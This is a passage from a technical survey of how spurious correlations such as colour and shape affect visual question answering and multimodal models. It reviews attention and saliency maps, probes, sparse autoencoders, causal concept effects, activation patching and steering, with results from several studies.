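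In the overall results of Ma and colleagues, adherence mostly improved with scale, although they conclude that it does not. In the InternVL3.5 family, the rate fell steadily from 51.5% at two billion parameters to 30.0% at 38 billion, and it declined similarly in the Qwen families. The main exception is InternVL3, where the rate stayed at about 37% between 38 and 78 billion parameters. In some individual categories of question, larger models had no consistent advantage, which fits the paper's conclusion better.

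For open models, they also measure how far the image changes the probability $p$ of the right answer, as the difference in log-odds:

$$\text{VIG} = \ln\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} - \ln\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}.$$

A rise from 10% without the image to 90% with it gives a gain of 4.4. Larger models had more items with a very high gain, but the share of items with a low gain did not shrink accordingly, and in some model families it grew. The average gain can therefore improve while strong expectations remain on some items.

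Asking one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, to reason step by step raised its adherence rate from 42.7% to 47.7%, and telling it to focus on the image lowered the rate only to 40.6%. As with VQA-CP, a better score can be misleading. One training method that penalises expected answers cut the rate to 32.1%, but the number of items the model got right without the image rose from 147 to 385, which suggests its expectations had become more random. The model's accuracy on MMStar, a general visual benchmark, fell from 70.9% to 56.2%.

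### What a wrong answer leaves open

A network that identifies shapes with 90% accuracy on familiar combinations of colour and shape, but 22% on swapped combinations such as cyan cubes, depends on the correlation between colour and shape. The network could get the same score because it mixed colour and shape in one feature, because training suppressed shape, or because the features were sound but the readout used them incorrectly. Testing more images would make the estimate more precise but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

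Tests on photographs often don't show which correlation caused an error. If a system calls a green banana yellow, the error may come from the word "banana" in the question or from the banana's shape in the image. Kervadec and colleagues replaced the image with a correct list of the objects in it. This can show whether imperfect vision contributes to the errors, but it requires training another network and does not locate the fault inside the original one.

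A good score on shifted data is also limited evidence, since a test can break only the correlations its designer thought of. Dancette and colleagues built a simple classifier from the rules they mined, and it scored over 22% on VQA-CP v2. The stacked attention network scored 25%, so a system could do nearly as well with shallow rules that VQA-CP leaves intact. VQA-VS breaks nine kinds of correlation, but they overlap, and 79% of the questions in its set for opening words also appear in its set for objects. All nine connect a cue to an answer, and the visual cues come from about 80 object categories. None tests whether one visual attribute of an object, such as its colour, affects how a network judges another, such as its material. Testing this on photographs would require annotations of both attributes and enough exceptions to their usual pairings, and the designer would first have to suspect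 that the two were connected.

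## Readings of a network's internal activity

Researchers examine the activity behind a wrong answer to distinguish between a mixed feature, a suppressed attribute and a misreading readout. Their main tools are attention and saliency maps, concept directions, probes and sparse autoencoders, none of which changes the network. But researchers must fit most of them to example data, and if colour and shape are correlated in that data, the tool can confuse the two just as the network might.

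### Attention maps

Most current VQA systems are transformers, in which each token (a word, an image patch or a detected object) gathers information from other tokens. At every layer, the network computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ for each token $i$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt d)},$$

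where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key. The weights for a token add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Each layer has several heads, which do this in parallel with different queries, keys and values. An attention map displays one head's weights, often as bright and dark patches over the image.

Suppose the question is "What shape is the cyan object?" and the network answers "cylinder" when the object is a cube. If the map is brightest over some other object, the network probably relied on the wrong region. If it is brightest over the cyan cube, the error arose in how the network processed that region. The map can't show whether the cause was a mixed feature, a suppressed attribute or a faulty readout, because an object's colour and shape occupy the same patches.

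A question that identifies an object by its shape is more informative. If the network attends to a grey cylinder when asked about "the cube", colour has influenced its choice of object, as it did in TbD-net's masks. But unlike those masks, attention weights aren't labelled with the attribute the head was selecting for.

*How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?* (Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues, 2021) compared attention in two copies of a small transformer. The standard copy received objects from a detector, which misses some and mislabels others. The other copy, the oracle, received the true objects from GQA's annotations. Using the true objects made accuracy depend much less on how rare the right answer was, as in the earlier GQA-OOD experiment.

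Each head was described by the number of tokens needed to reach 90% of its attention. A head that gives 95% of its weight to one token has a count of 1, and a head that spreads its weight evenly over 36 tokens has a count of 33. Some of the oracle's heads were sharply focused and others nearly uniform. A third group switched between the two depending on the input, mostly in the oracle. The oracle's heads that pass information from the image to the words also had a wider variety of patterns than the standard model's.

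The attention patterns also varied with the task. Kervadec and colleagues sorted the questions by 54 operations, such as filtering objects by colour. Attention tended to be focused for operations that choose between options, and was broad for checking the weather in a photograph. *VisQA* (2021) presents the interactive tool they used to explore these attention maps.

Kervadec and colleagues conclude that noisy vision makes a network more likely to rely on shortcuts, and the accuracy on rare answers supports this. The attention maps are weaker evidence, since attention can vary without the reasoning being correct, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no formal proof. They describe the oracle's input as object classes and positions and don't mention colours, so a head that changes its behaviour on colour questions may be responding to the question's wording.

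A related approach is to find the layer at which the image begins to affect the answer. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) calls this the visual integration point and studies it in nine multimodal models on six datasets. It compares a model's activity layer by layer with and without the image. If the two hardly differ even in late layers, a language prior is probably producing the answer. This comparison would not detect a confusion between colour and shape, because a network that calls every cyan cube a cylinder depends heavily on the image. Comparing the activity for a cyan cube with that for a grey one would test for this confusion more directly.

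### Saliency maps

A saliency map estimates how much each pixel affects an answer. The simplest version uses the gradient $\partial s_a/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score $s_a$ for answer $a$ changes with pixel $x_i$. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients sums the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals while working backwards through the network.

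These maps also show regions of an image rather than attributes, so they should work best when the spurious attribute occupies its own region. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this favourable case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to every image of one class.

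They then checked that the contaminated models relied on the added signal. They added it to images that a model had placed in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the contaminated class. A model counted as contaminated if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

The ideal map for a contaminated model would highlight only the tag. The table shows the structural similarity between the real maps and this ideal on images with a tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5–0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

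| Method | Hand X-rays, contaminated model | Hand X-rays, clean model | Dogs, contaminated model | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not a model relied on it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the clean model than in the contaminated one. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

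Someone who doesn't suspect a tag will probably inspect ordinary images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of the contaminated and clean models on such images and concluded that the maps did not reveal the problem. However, for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps was only 0.32–0.42, weak by their own scale, so the contamination did change the maps. Still, people rarely have a clean model to compare against, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

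Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For contaminated models, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who also saw an explanation but had no warning about spurious signals. The explanations therefore made people hesitate without leading them to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for the explanation method based on concept directions and stayed at 3 for the others.

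*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part, arguing that some explanations may detect unknown correlations. It proposes a way to score all types of explanation on the same scale, again by comparing models that do and don't rely on a spurious signal. The dispute is about how much information explanations contain. Even if they contain enough to detect an unknown correlation, it would remain unclear whether a person could use that information without a model that doesn't rely on the signal for comparison.

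### Concept directions

A concept direction is a direction in a network's activity that stands for a concept such as "cube". The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activity for cylinders from the average activity for cubes. Suppose that the representation is linearly factored and the objects are all grey or cyan. If a share $p$ of the cubes and a share $q$ of the cylinders are grey, the result is

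$$v = (u_{\text{cube}} - u_{\text{cylinder}}) + (p - q)(u_{\text{grey}} - u_{\text{cyan}}).$$

The second term is contamination from colour. If 90% of the cubes and 10% of the cylinders are grey, the supposed shape direction contains 80% of the colour difference, even though the network represents shape and colour separately. The term disappears when the share of grey objects is the same for both shapes.

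With balanced images, concept directions can help distinguish the three faults. An experimenter can compute one shape direction from grey objects and another from cyan objects. If the two differ greatly, the network represents shape differently depending on colour, which indicates mixing. If both are very short compared with the other variation in the activity, shape may have been suppressed. If they are long and similar, but moving the activity along them barely changes the score for "cube", the readout is probably at fault.

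TCAV, the concept-direction method that Adebayo and colleagues tested, trains a linear classifier to separate images that have a concept from other images, and takes the classifier's direction as the direction for that concept. It then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class, and reports the share of images for which it would.

TCAV detected the contaminated models' reliance on the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for those concepts. It did not detect reliance on the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the contaminated and clean models. TCAV also produced fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. It can therefore help to confirm a suspicion, but someone must first suspect a particular concept and collect images of it.

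### Probes that use the wrong attribute

A linear probe for cubes calculates

$$\hat p(\text{cube}) = \sigma(w^\top h + c),$$

where $h$ is the activity of one layer, $w$ and $c$ are the numbers that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. If every cube in its training data is grey and every cylinder cyan, the probe may learn colour instead of shape.

A probe for shape can use colour even when the network's shape feature is enough to classify every example correctly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen with a max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. They assume that the network stores the concept and a correlated attribute in separate parts of its activity, and that the concept's part alone is enough for perfect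 accuracy. If the correlated attribute also predicts the label correctly for the examples nearest to the ideal boundary, the probe will give it some weight.

A max-margin probe can rely on colour even when shape alone is enough to classify every example correctly. Suppose the activity consists of a shape value, which is positive for cubes and negative for cylinders, and a colour value, which is 1 for grey and −1 for cyan. Cubes that are hard to recognise have the activity $(1, 1)$ and clear ones have $(2, -1)$. Cylinders have the opposite values, so the hard ones are cyan and the clear ones are grey. A probe that uses only shape classifies all of these correctly, and the nearest examples are 1 unit from its boundary. The weights $(2/3, 1/3)$ also classify them all correctly and increase this distance to 1.34, so a max-margin probe uses these weights. It would then misclassify a cyan cube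 with a shape value below 0.5, which the shape-only probe would classify correctly.

Kumar and colleagues ran their experiments on text. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "never", so negation is a spurious cue. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, only on examples without negation words, so that representing negation would not help the classifier. They then trained probes to detect negation from the classifier's activity, using datasets in which the presence of negation matched the presence of contradiction in 50% to nearly 100% of the examples.

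At 50%, where negation and contradiction were unrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which correctly suggested that the activity contained no information about negation. Its accuracy rose with the correlation because the probe was using the information about contradiction. In an artificial task where the concept was present, the probe's accuracy started at about 94.5% and also rose with the correlation. A correlated dataset can therefore make a probe detect an attribute that isn't there, or exaggerate how clearly the network represents one that is.

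Kumar and colleagues propose a score for how far a probe relies on the wrong attribute:

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe on conflicting items}}{\text{accuracy of a clean probe on conflicting items}}\right|.$$

To get a clean probe, researchers train it on a subset in which the correlated attribute has only one value. For shape, the subset could contain only grey objects, so the probe can't use colour to predict shape. If the clean probe identifies 90% of conflicting items correctly and the original probe 45%, the score is 0.5.

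A clean probe, such as one trained on grey objects, can help to diagnose mixing. If it recognises grey cubes but not cyan ones, the network's signal for shape depends on colour. If it recognises both, the original probe's low accuracy came from its training data.

### Balanced fitting and held-out combinations

The general remedy is to train the probe on balanced combinations and test it on combinations left out of its training. For a network trained on CoGenT's Condition A, an experimenter would render new scenes in which every colour appears equally often on every shape, then record the network's activity at each object's location without training the network further. The experimenter would train the probe on most of the 24 combinations of colour and shape, test it on the others, and repeat this with different combinations left out.

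Balancing colour across shapes stops the probe from gaining accuracy by using colour. Testing on held-out combinations catches a flexible probe that has learned "cyan cube" and "grey cube" as unrelated categories, and would otherwise score highly even if the network had no common signal for cubes. Leaving out combinations brings back a slight correlation between colour and shape, so it's better to leave out only a few at a time.

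Comparing a probe's score on the trained network with a score from an untrained network can reveal suppression of a feature, and comparing it with the network's own answers can reveal errors in how the network reads out the feature. If the probe does well on familiar combinations of features but poorly on held-out ones, the network has probably mixed the features.

For photographs, a researcher can discard images until the combinations are equally common, but this requires examples of each one. If no photograph shows a cyan cube, the researcher would need new images, and edited images can introduce new regularities that a probe may use.

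### Sparse autoencoders and their loss

A sparse autoencoder, unlike a probe or a concept direction, doesn't need an attribute chosen in advance. Its encoder turns the activity $h$ into a list of feature values $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU function. The list is normally much longer than $h$, but most of its entries are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity as a weighted sum of learned directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$:

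$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values. Researchers then look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and try to say what those images have in common.

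If the network has learned an entangled feature, the dictionary might contain a feature that responds to grey cubes but not cyan ones, and no feature for cubes in general. If training has suppressed shape, no feature or small group of features should vary with shape on balanced images. A feature that responds to cubes of every colour, including a cyan cube that the network misclassifies as a cylinder, would suggest that the network represents shape but its readout uses that information incorrectly.

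The autoencoder can also create the mixing itself. Suppose the network has separate, perpendicular directions for "cyan" and "cylinder", each of length 1, but the two always appear together in the autoencoder's training data. Two separate features with a value of 1 each incur a penalty of 2. One merged feature, pointing halfway between the two directions, rebuilds the activity equally well with a value, and therefore a penalty, of only 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged feature, however large the dictionary is.

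Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that a partial correlation can cause a similar problem when the dictionary is too small. They call the effect feature hedging because the autoencoder reduces its error by partly representing a feature it has no room for. They began with artificial activity built from two perpendicular features and an autoencoder that could learn only one.

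An autoencoder with room for only one of two features learned the more common one correctly when the features were independent. When the less common feature could appear only alongside the other, the autoencoder mixed it into the learned feature at about a quarter of the main component's size. A weaker positive correlation also caused mixing, unless the sparsity penalty was high. When the two features tended not to occur together, the autoencoder mixed in a negative amount of the less common one, and a higher penalty did not help. When the autoencoder had room for both features, it separated them despite the correlation.

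The calculation is short for a single learned direction of length 1. Suppose that 30% of inputs contain "cylinder" alone, 10% contain "cylinder" and "cyan", and the rest contain neither. If $\theta$ is the angle by which the direction tilts from "cylinder" towards "cyan", the lowest error comes from maximising

$$0.3\cos^2\theta + 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

The maximum is at $\tan\theta \approx 0.30$, so the best feature is "cylinder" plus about 30% of "cyan". Swapping the two percentages raises the share of "cyan" to about 85%. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for both cases and also found that a mixture minimizes it.

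They then studied two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They added 64 features to a trained autoencoder, continued training it, and measured how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones. An old feature that had partly covered a new one should lose that part. They subtracted the movement expected from chance and compared the result with an autoencoder trained for the same additional time without new features. They tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging was much stronger in the small ones, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer, but it occurred at every size. They did not test vision models, although the cause they identify does not depend on the kind of data.

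A larger dictionary can have the opposite problem, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. A general feature stops activating on cases that have their own specific feature. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate on New York. In a VQA network, a feature for cubes might not activate on cyan cubes because another feature represents "cyan cube". Someone could mistake this for a fault in the network. One sign of absorption is that the decoder direction for "cyan cube" includes the direction for "cube".

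### Can people interpret the features of vision models?

Even without correlated attributes, the features in a vision dictionary may be hard to interpret. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether common quality measures agree. They trained autoencoders on the activity of three vision encoders, including DINOv2, using photographs of birds and other objects.

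Their main measure is how well an explanation of a feature predicts the feature's activity. A captioning model describes each patch of an image. A language model takes the descriptions and the feature's activation for each patch in five images that strongly activate the feature, and generates an explanation of what the feature represents. A language model then uses this explanation to predict the activations in five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Chiaburu and colleagues checked this procedure against human judgments in a user study.

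The standard measures, such as reconstruction quality, sparsity and the overlap between dictionary directions, did not correlate with one another or with the explanation test score. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that people can interpret the features. A high score on the explanation test also wouldn't rule out entanglement. If nearly all bananas in the images are yellow, the explanations "banana" and "yellow fruit" predict almost the same activations, and distinguishing them would take an image such as one of a green banana.

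Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found that features in the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B often respond to unrelated parts of an image. One feature for a park bench also responded to grass. At layer 15, a measure of how consistently features represent one concept was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. To address this, they grouped neighbouring, related image patches and encouraged each feature to cover a whole group, which raised the average overlap between features and meaningful image regions from 0.516 to 0.594.

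This remedy should help separate a bench from the grass around it, but not the bench's colour from its shape. Colour and shape belong to the same region, so a feature that mixes them could still cover that region perfectly.

In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) suggest that much apparent entanglement comes from looking at the activity along the wrong axes. Their method, CEDAR, rotates the activity so that a few coordinates carry most of the information about each image. Participants in their user studies preferred its explanations to those of a sparse autoencoder. A rotation would fix the problem when attributes have perpendicular directions but no single coordinate tracks each one. But because a rotation preserves angles, it can't give colour and shape separate axes if their directions are far from perpendicular.

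Overlapping directions need not do any harm, according to Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. They measure the interaction between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i^\top d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j],$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions and the second factor is the average product of their values. If two features are never active together, the interaction is zero, however much their directions overlap. On data without cyan cubes, the interaction between "cyan" and "cube" would therefore be close to zero, and the overlap would become visible only when a cyan cube appeared. This measure also needs balanced images to reveal the fault.

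### A worker near an excavator

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, applied several of these tools to current multimodal models to investigate why they report danger when a construction worker stands well clear of an excavator. The model may fail to recognise the worker or the excavator, or fail to represent the distance between them. It may also represent the distance correctly but have a faulty readout that bases the answer mainly on the two being present together.

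Zhou made 355 pairs of images from photographs of building sites. In each pair, the same cut-out worker appears once near the excavator and once far from it, and the rest of the scene is identical. The models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE". Qwen answered "HAZARD" for 84.5% of the near images and 74.1% of the far ones. InternVL answered "HAZARD" for every image. The distance still had some influence on both models, because the score for "HAZARD" was higher for the near image in 78.6% of pairs for Qwen and 73.2% for InternVL.

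Zhou trained linear probes to distinguish near images from far ones, and kept both images of each pair in the same split, training or test, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a scene. The table compares the probes with the models' answers. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random near image scores higher than a random far one, so guessing would give 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on near and far images.

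| Model | AUROC of answer score | AUROC of probe | Balanced accuracy of answer (%) | Balanced accuracy of probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.681 | 0.824 | 55.2 | 74.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.633 | 0.913 | 50.0 | 83.1 |

In Qwen, probes also recovered the presence of a worker and of an excavator almost perfectly. The distance between them was harder to recover. The distance probe reached an AUROC of about 0.70 in the vision encoder and peaked at 0.823 in layer 21 of the language model, before declining in the last layers. For 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms, the probes correctly indicated that the worker and the excavator were both present and far apart.

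The sparse autoencoders, by contrast, had no single feature that detected distance well. The best one had an AUROC of 0.548, little better than guessing, compared with 0.857 for workers and 0.826 for excavators. Someone who searched only for a single "far away" feature would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't represent distance. Zhou concludes that the model spreads information about distance over many features. Another possibility is that the autoencoders lost some of that information, since they reproduced only 79.5–83.9% of the variation in Qwen's activity. A probe trained on the reconstructed activity could test this.

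The worker's distance from the excavator could influence the models without changing many answers because a positive score means "HAZARD", and the average scores stayed positive. Moving the worker away lowered Qwen's average score from about 1.30 to 0.68 and InternVL's from 9.06 to 8.03. When Zhou removed the worker altogether, Qwen answered "HAZARD" for only 11% of the scenes. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as then moving that worker close to it.

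For Qwen, this supports the view that seeing a worker and an excavator together produces most of the false alarms. The evidence is weaker for InternVL, which answered "HAZARD" for every scene without a worker and for 52% of photographs that showed only a worker. It seems to generally tend to report danger when given this prompt. Zhou did not examine the models' training data, so the study does not establish where either tendency came from.

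The probe results also need caution. Balanced accuracy partly depends on where a model sets the threshold between the two answers, and the probes had hundreds of labelled examples for setting it. AUROC avoids this problem, but differences between scenes affect it. The probes may also have used something other than distance. When asked directly, Qwen answered that a worker was visible in 68.7% of near images but only 54.6% of far ones, so the worker's visibility was correlated with distance.

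Zhou also tested the probes on 140 unedited photographs, all showing a worker and an excavator. In half of them, people had judged that the worker was inside the machine's operating radius. The probes for workers and excavators still worked, but the AUROC of the distance probe fell to 0.521. These photographs had several workers and varied viewpoints, and danger was defined differently for them, so the failure doesn't prove that Qwen represents distance only in edited images. Still, the evidence for a misreading readout is strong only for the edited pairs.

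### Readable but unused

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the attribute. In the linear model with two weights, the input contains the shape value directly, so a balanced probe would recover shape perfectly even though the model's output depends mostly on colour. The probe would score just as well if the weight on shape were zero and shape had no effect on the model's output.

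A sparse autoencoder feature may respond to every cube because it helps reconstruct the network's activity, even if no later layer depends on it. Gradient-based methods such as TCAV come closer to measuring use, because they estimate how a very small change in the activity would affect the answer. That estimate may not hold for a large change, such as the one caused by replacing a cylinder with a cube.

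In the construction study, Zhou changed Qwen's decision using the model's own information about distance. Qwen then correctly classified 58% of far scenes as safe, up from 36%, and was no less sensitive to real hazards. This is better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the information could support a correct answer. But Zhou used the probe to decide when to apply the correction, so the result doesn't show that Qwen had been using the same information in the same way.

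## Interventions on images and activations

Researchers test whether a network uses an attribute by changing only that attribute and checking whether the answer changes. If repainting a grey cube cyan changes the answer to "What shape is it?", then colour affects the network's answers about shape. Researchers can change the attribute in the image, which shows whether it affects the answer, or in the network's activations, which can also show where in the network it has an effect.

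### Removing objects from photographs

A network can respond wrongly to an image edit by changing its answer when the edit has nothing to do with the question, or by keeping its answer when the edit should change it. In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) tested three VQA systems for both faults on photographs from VQA v2. Their edits remove whole objects and don't alter the remaining objects' attributes.

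One image-editing method starts with human-drawn outlines of objects in 80 categories and a list that links words such as "player" and "kid" to the category "person". It removes a category only if neither the question nor the answer mentions it, and a generative network fills the gap with plausible background. The method skips objects that cover more than 10% of the image or overlap much with the object the question asks about, and it uses only questions on which all ten human answers agreed. For counting questions, it instead removes one of the objects to be counted, so the right answer falls by one.

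| | No attention (%) | Attention (%) | Modular (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original photographs | 60.2 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| Answer changed after an irrelevant removal | 17.9 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 7.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 6.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy on original counting questions | 39.4 | 49.9 | 47.9 |
| Count not one lower after a relevant removal | 81.4 | 78.4 | 78.9 |

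The system with attention was the most accurate, but the modular one was slightly more stable. The edits corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. In the system without attention, nearly 18% of answers changed but accuracy fell by only half a point, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

When removing an object from an image corrects a wrong answer, that is useful evidence that the object had been misleading the system. For example, removing a pink umbrella corrected an answer about the colour of a balloon. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that random changes would produce such corrections only about 0.01% of the time. That baseline is too low because it treats all 3,000 possible answers as equally likely, whereas an uncertain system usually chooses between a few plausible ones.

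The counting results are harder to interpret because the systems were often wrong before the edit. Of the counts that were right at first, roughly 63–73% became wrong. A system that always answers "2" would get all of its initially correct counts wrong after the edit, but it would also go from wrong to right whenever the edit reduced three objects to two. Changes from wrong to right made up 21–25% of the results, and some of them may come from a language prior.

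### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined a measure for the average result of such edits. If $f(I)$ is a classifier's output for image $I$, the effect of a concept $C$ is

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)].$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to the image and leaving everything else unchanged. Without the $do$, the formula would compare images that happen to contain the concept with images that don't, so the result would also include the effect of anything that tends to appear with the concept.

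In the simplest example, a classifier distinguishes horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each bar is red or green, and a program can switch its colour exactly. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, switching the colour had no effect on the output. Comparing outputs for red and green bars without intervening still gave a difference of 0.21, and TCAV, a method based on concept directions, gave colour a score of 0.76. With enough training data, switching the colour still had no effect when the shares were 90% and 10%.

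At 99% and 1%, the causal effect rose to 0.58, so the classifier relied on colour. The comparison without an intervention gave 1.00, but a perfect classifier that ignored colour would have given 0.98. That comparison therefore measures the correlation in the data and is weak evidence about the network.

In VQA, $f$ could be the probability of the answer "cube", and $C$ could be whether the object is cyan or grey. The average effect should be zero if the network uses only the object's shape to answer. But it can also be zero if errors cancel out, for example if cyan made the network mistake cubes for cylinders and cylinders for cubes. It's safer to calculate the effect for each shape separately.

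Nobody can switch an attribute exactly in a photograph, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. Generating both images gave an estimated effect of 0.59 in the 99% case, close to the true value, while editing an existing image gave 0.30. When 99% of the horizontal bars and half of the vertical ones were red, editing gave 0.04 instead of 0.39. The generative network learns from the same correlated data as the classifier, so it can mix the same attributes. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking the method on a concept that must have a large effect and on a random one that should have none. An estimate can't be trusted if the method fails either check, and may still be wrong if it passes both.

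### Ablation, patching and steering

Edits to internal activity take one of three main forms. *Ablation* removes something. The experimenter runs the network normally, runs it again with one component's output set to zero, and compares the answers. To ablate a feature $k$ of a sparse autoencoder, the experimenter subtracts the feature's contribution from the activity and lets the later layers continue:

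$$h' = h - z_k d_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's value and $d_k$ its direction.

*Activation patching* replaces part of the activity in one run, the target, with the corresponding part from another, the source. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), for instance, each patch replaces a single activation at one token and one layer and leaves everything else in the target run unchanged. To measure the result, let $\Delta$ be the network's score for one answer minus its score for another. The restoration score is

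$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}.$$

It is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if the patched run gives the same score difference as the source.

The choice of source and target determines what a patch can test. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common method that adds enough noise to all the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component. This finds components that carry visual information, but it can't separate colour from shape because the noise destroys both. Patching between two images that differ in only one attribute can separate them. *V-SEAM* (2025) takes this approach, editing an attribute, object or relation in a VQA image and then patching the activations.

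*Steering* adds a chosen vector $v$ to a model's activations $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector is often the difference between the average activations in two situations. Perez and colleagues did similar arithmetic on FiLM's parameters.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) describes patching as a test of whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and ablation as a test of whether it is necessary. A component can be sufficient without being necessary if another one does the same job, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the component.

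### Blue strawberries

In photographs, the kind of object and its colour are correlated, much as shape and colour are in CoGenT. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made 575 images that break this correlation. They chose objects with a well-known colour, found a picture of each on a white background, and changed the hue inside the object's outline while keeping its texture and shading. They also made 877 images with unusual relative sizes, such as a fly larger than a strawberry.

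Three models with about seven billion parameters each answered questions about the image, such as "What color is this strawberry?", and about general knowledge, such as "What color are most strawberries?" On recoloured images, they got 82–84% of the image questions right. Their accuracy on the general-knowledge questions was 84–87% with ordinary images but only 38–47% with recoloured ones. They often gave the colour in the image instead of the usual one, which is the opposite of the error of calling a green banana yellow because bananas usually are.

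To see how the answer develops, Golovanevsky and colleagues used early decoding, which applies the network's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. In LLaVA-Next, the usual colour became more probable in the middle and later layers, before the colour in the image overtook it near the end. When the question asked for the usual colour, the two answers commonly changed places only in LLaVA-Next, where this happened in 58% of colour items, compared with 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro.

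For steering, they gave each model the same recoloured image with both questions and averaged the difference in activity at the last token:

$$v = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_i^{\text{this}} - h_i^{\text{most}}\right).$$

They added $v$ at several consecutive layers to move answers towards the image, and added the opposite vector to move them towards general knowledge. The table gives the share of initially wrong answers that changed as intended.

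| Model | Colour, towards image (%) | Colour, towards knowledge (%) | Size, towards image (%) | Size, towards knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9 | 57.2 | 66.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6 | 56.8 | 85.5 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0 | 46.3 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

On average, steering towards the image changed 92.5% of these colour answers and 74.6% of the size answers. The best layers for steering colour were about half to three quarters of the way through each model.

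These rates show that activity at those layers can control which source of information the model follows. They don't show that the model has a separate feature for the strawberry's colour, because $v$ comes from a difference in the wording of the question. Adding $v$ may work mainly by making the model treat one question as the other. Adding $v$ also had a stronger effect than changing the wording. In LLaVA-Next, the shift of attention towards the image was 40% with steering and 13% with the change of question.

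### Where the image and prior knowledge compete

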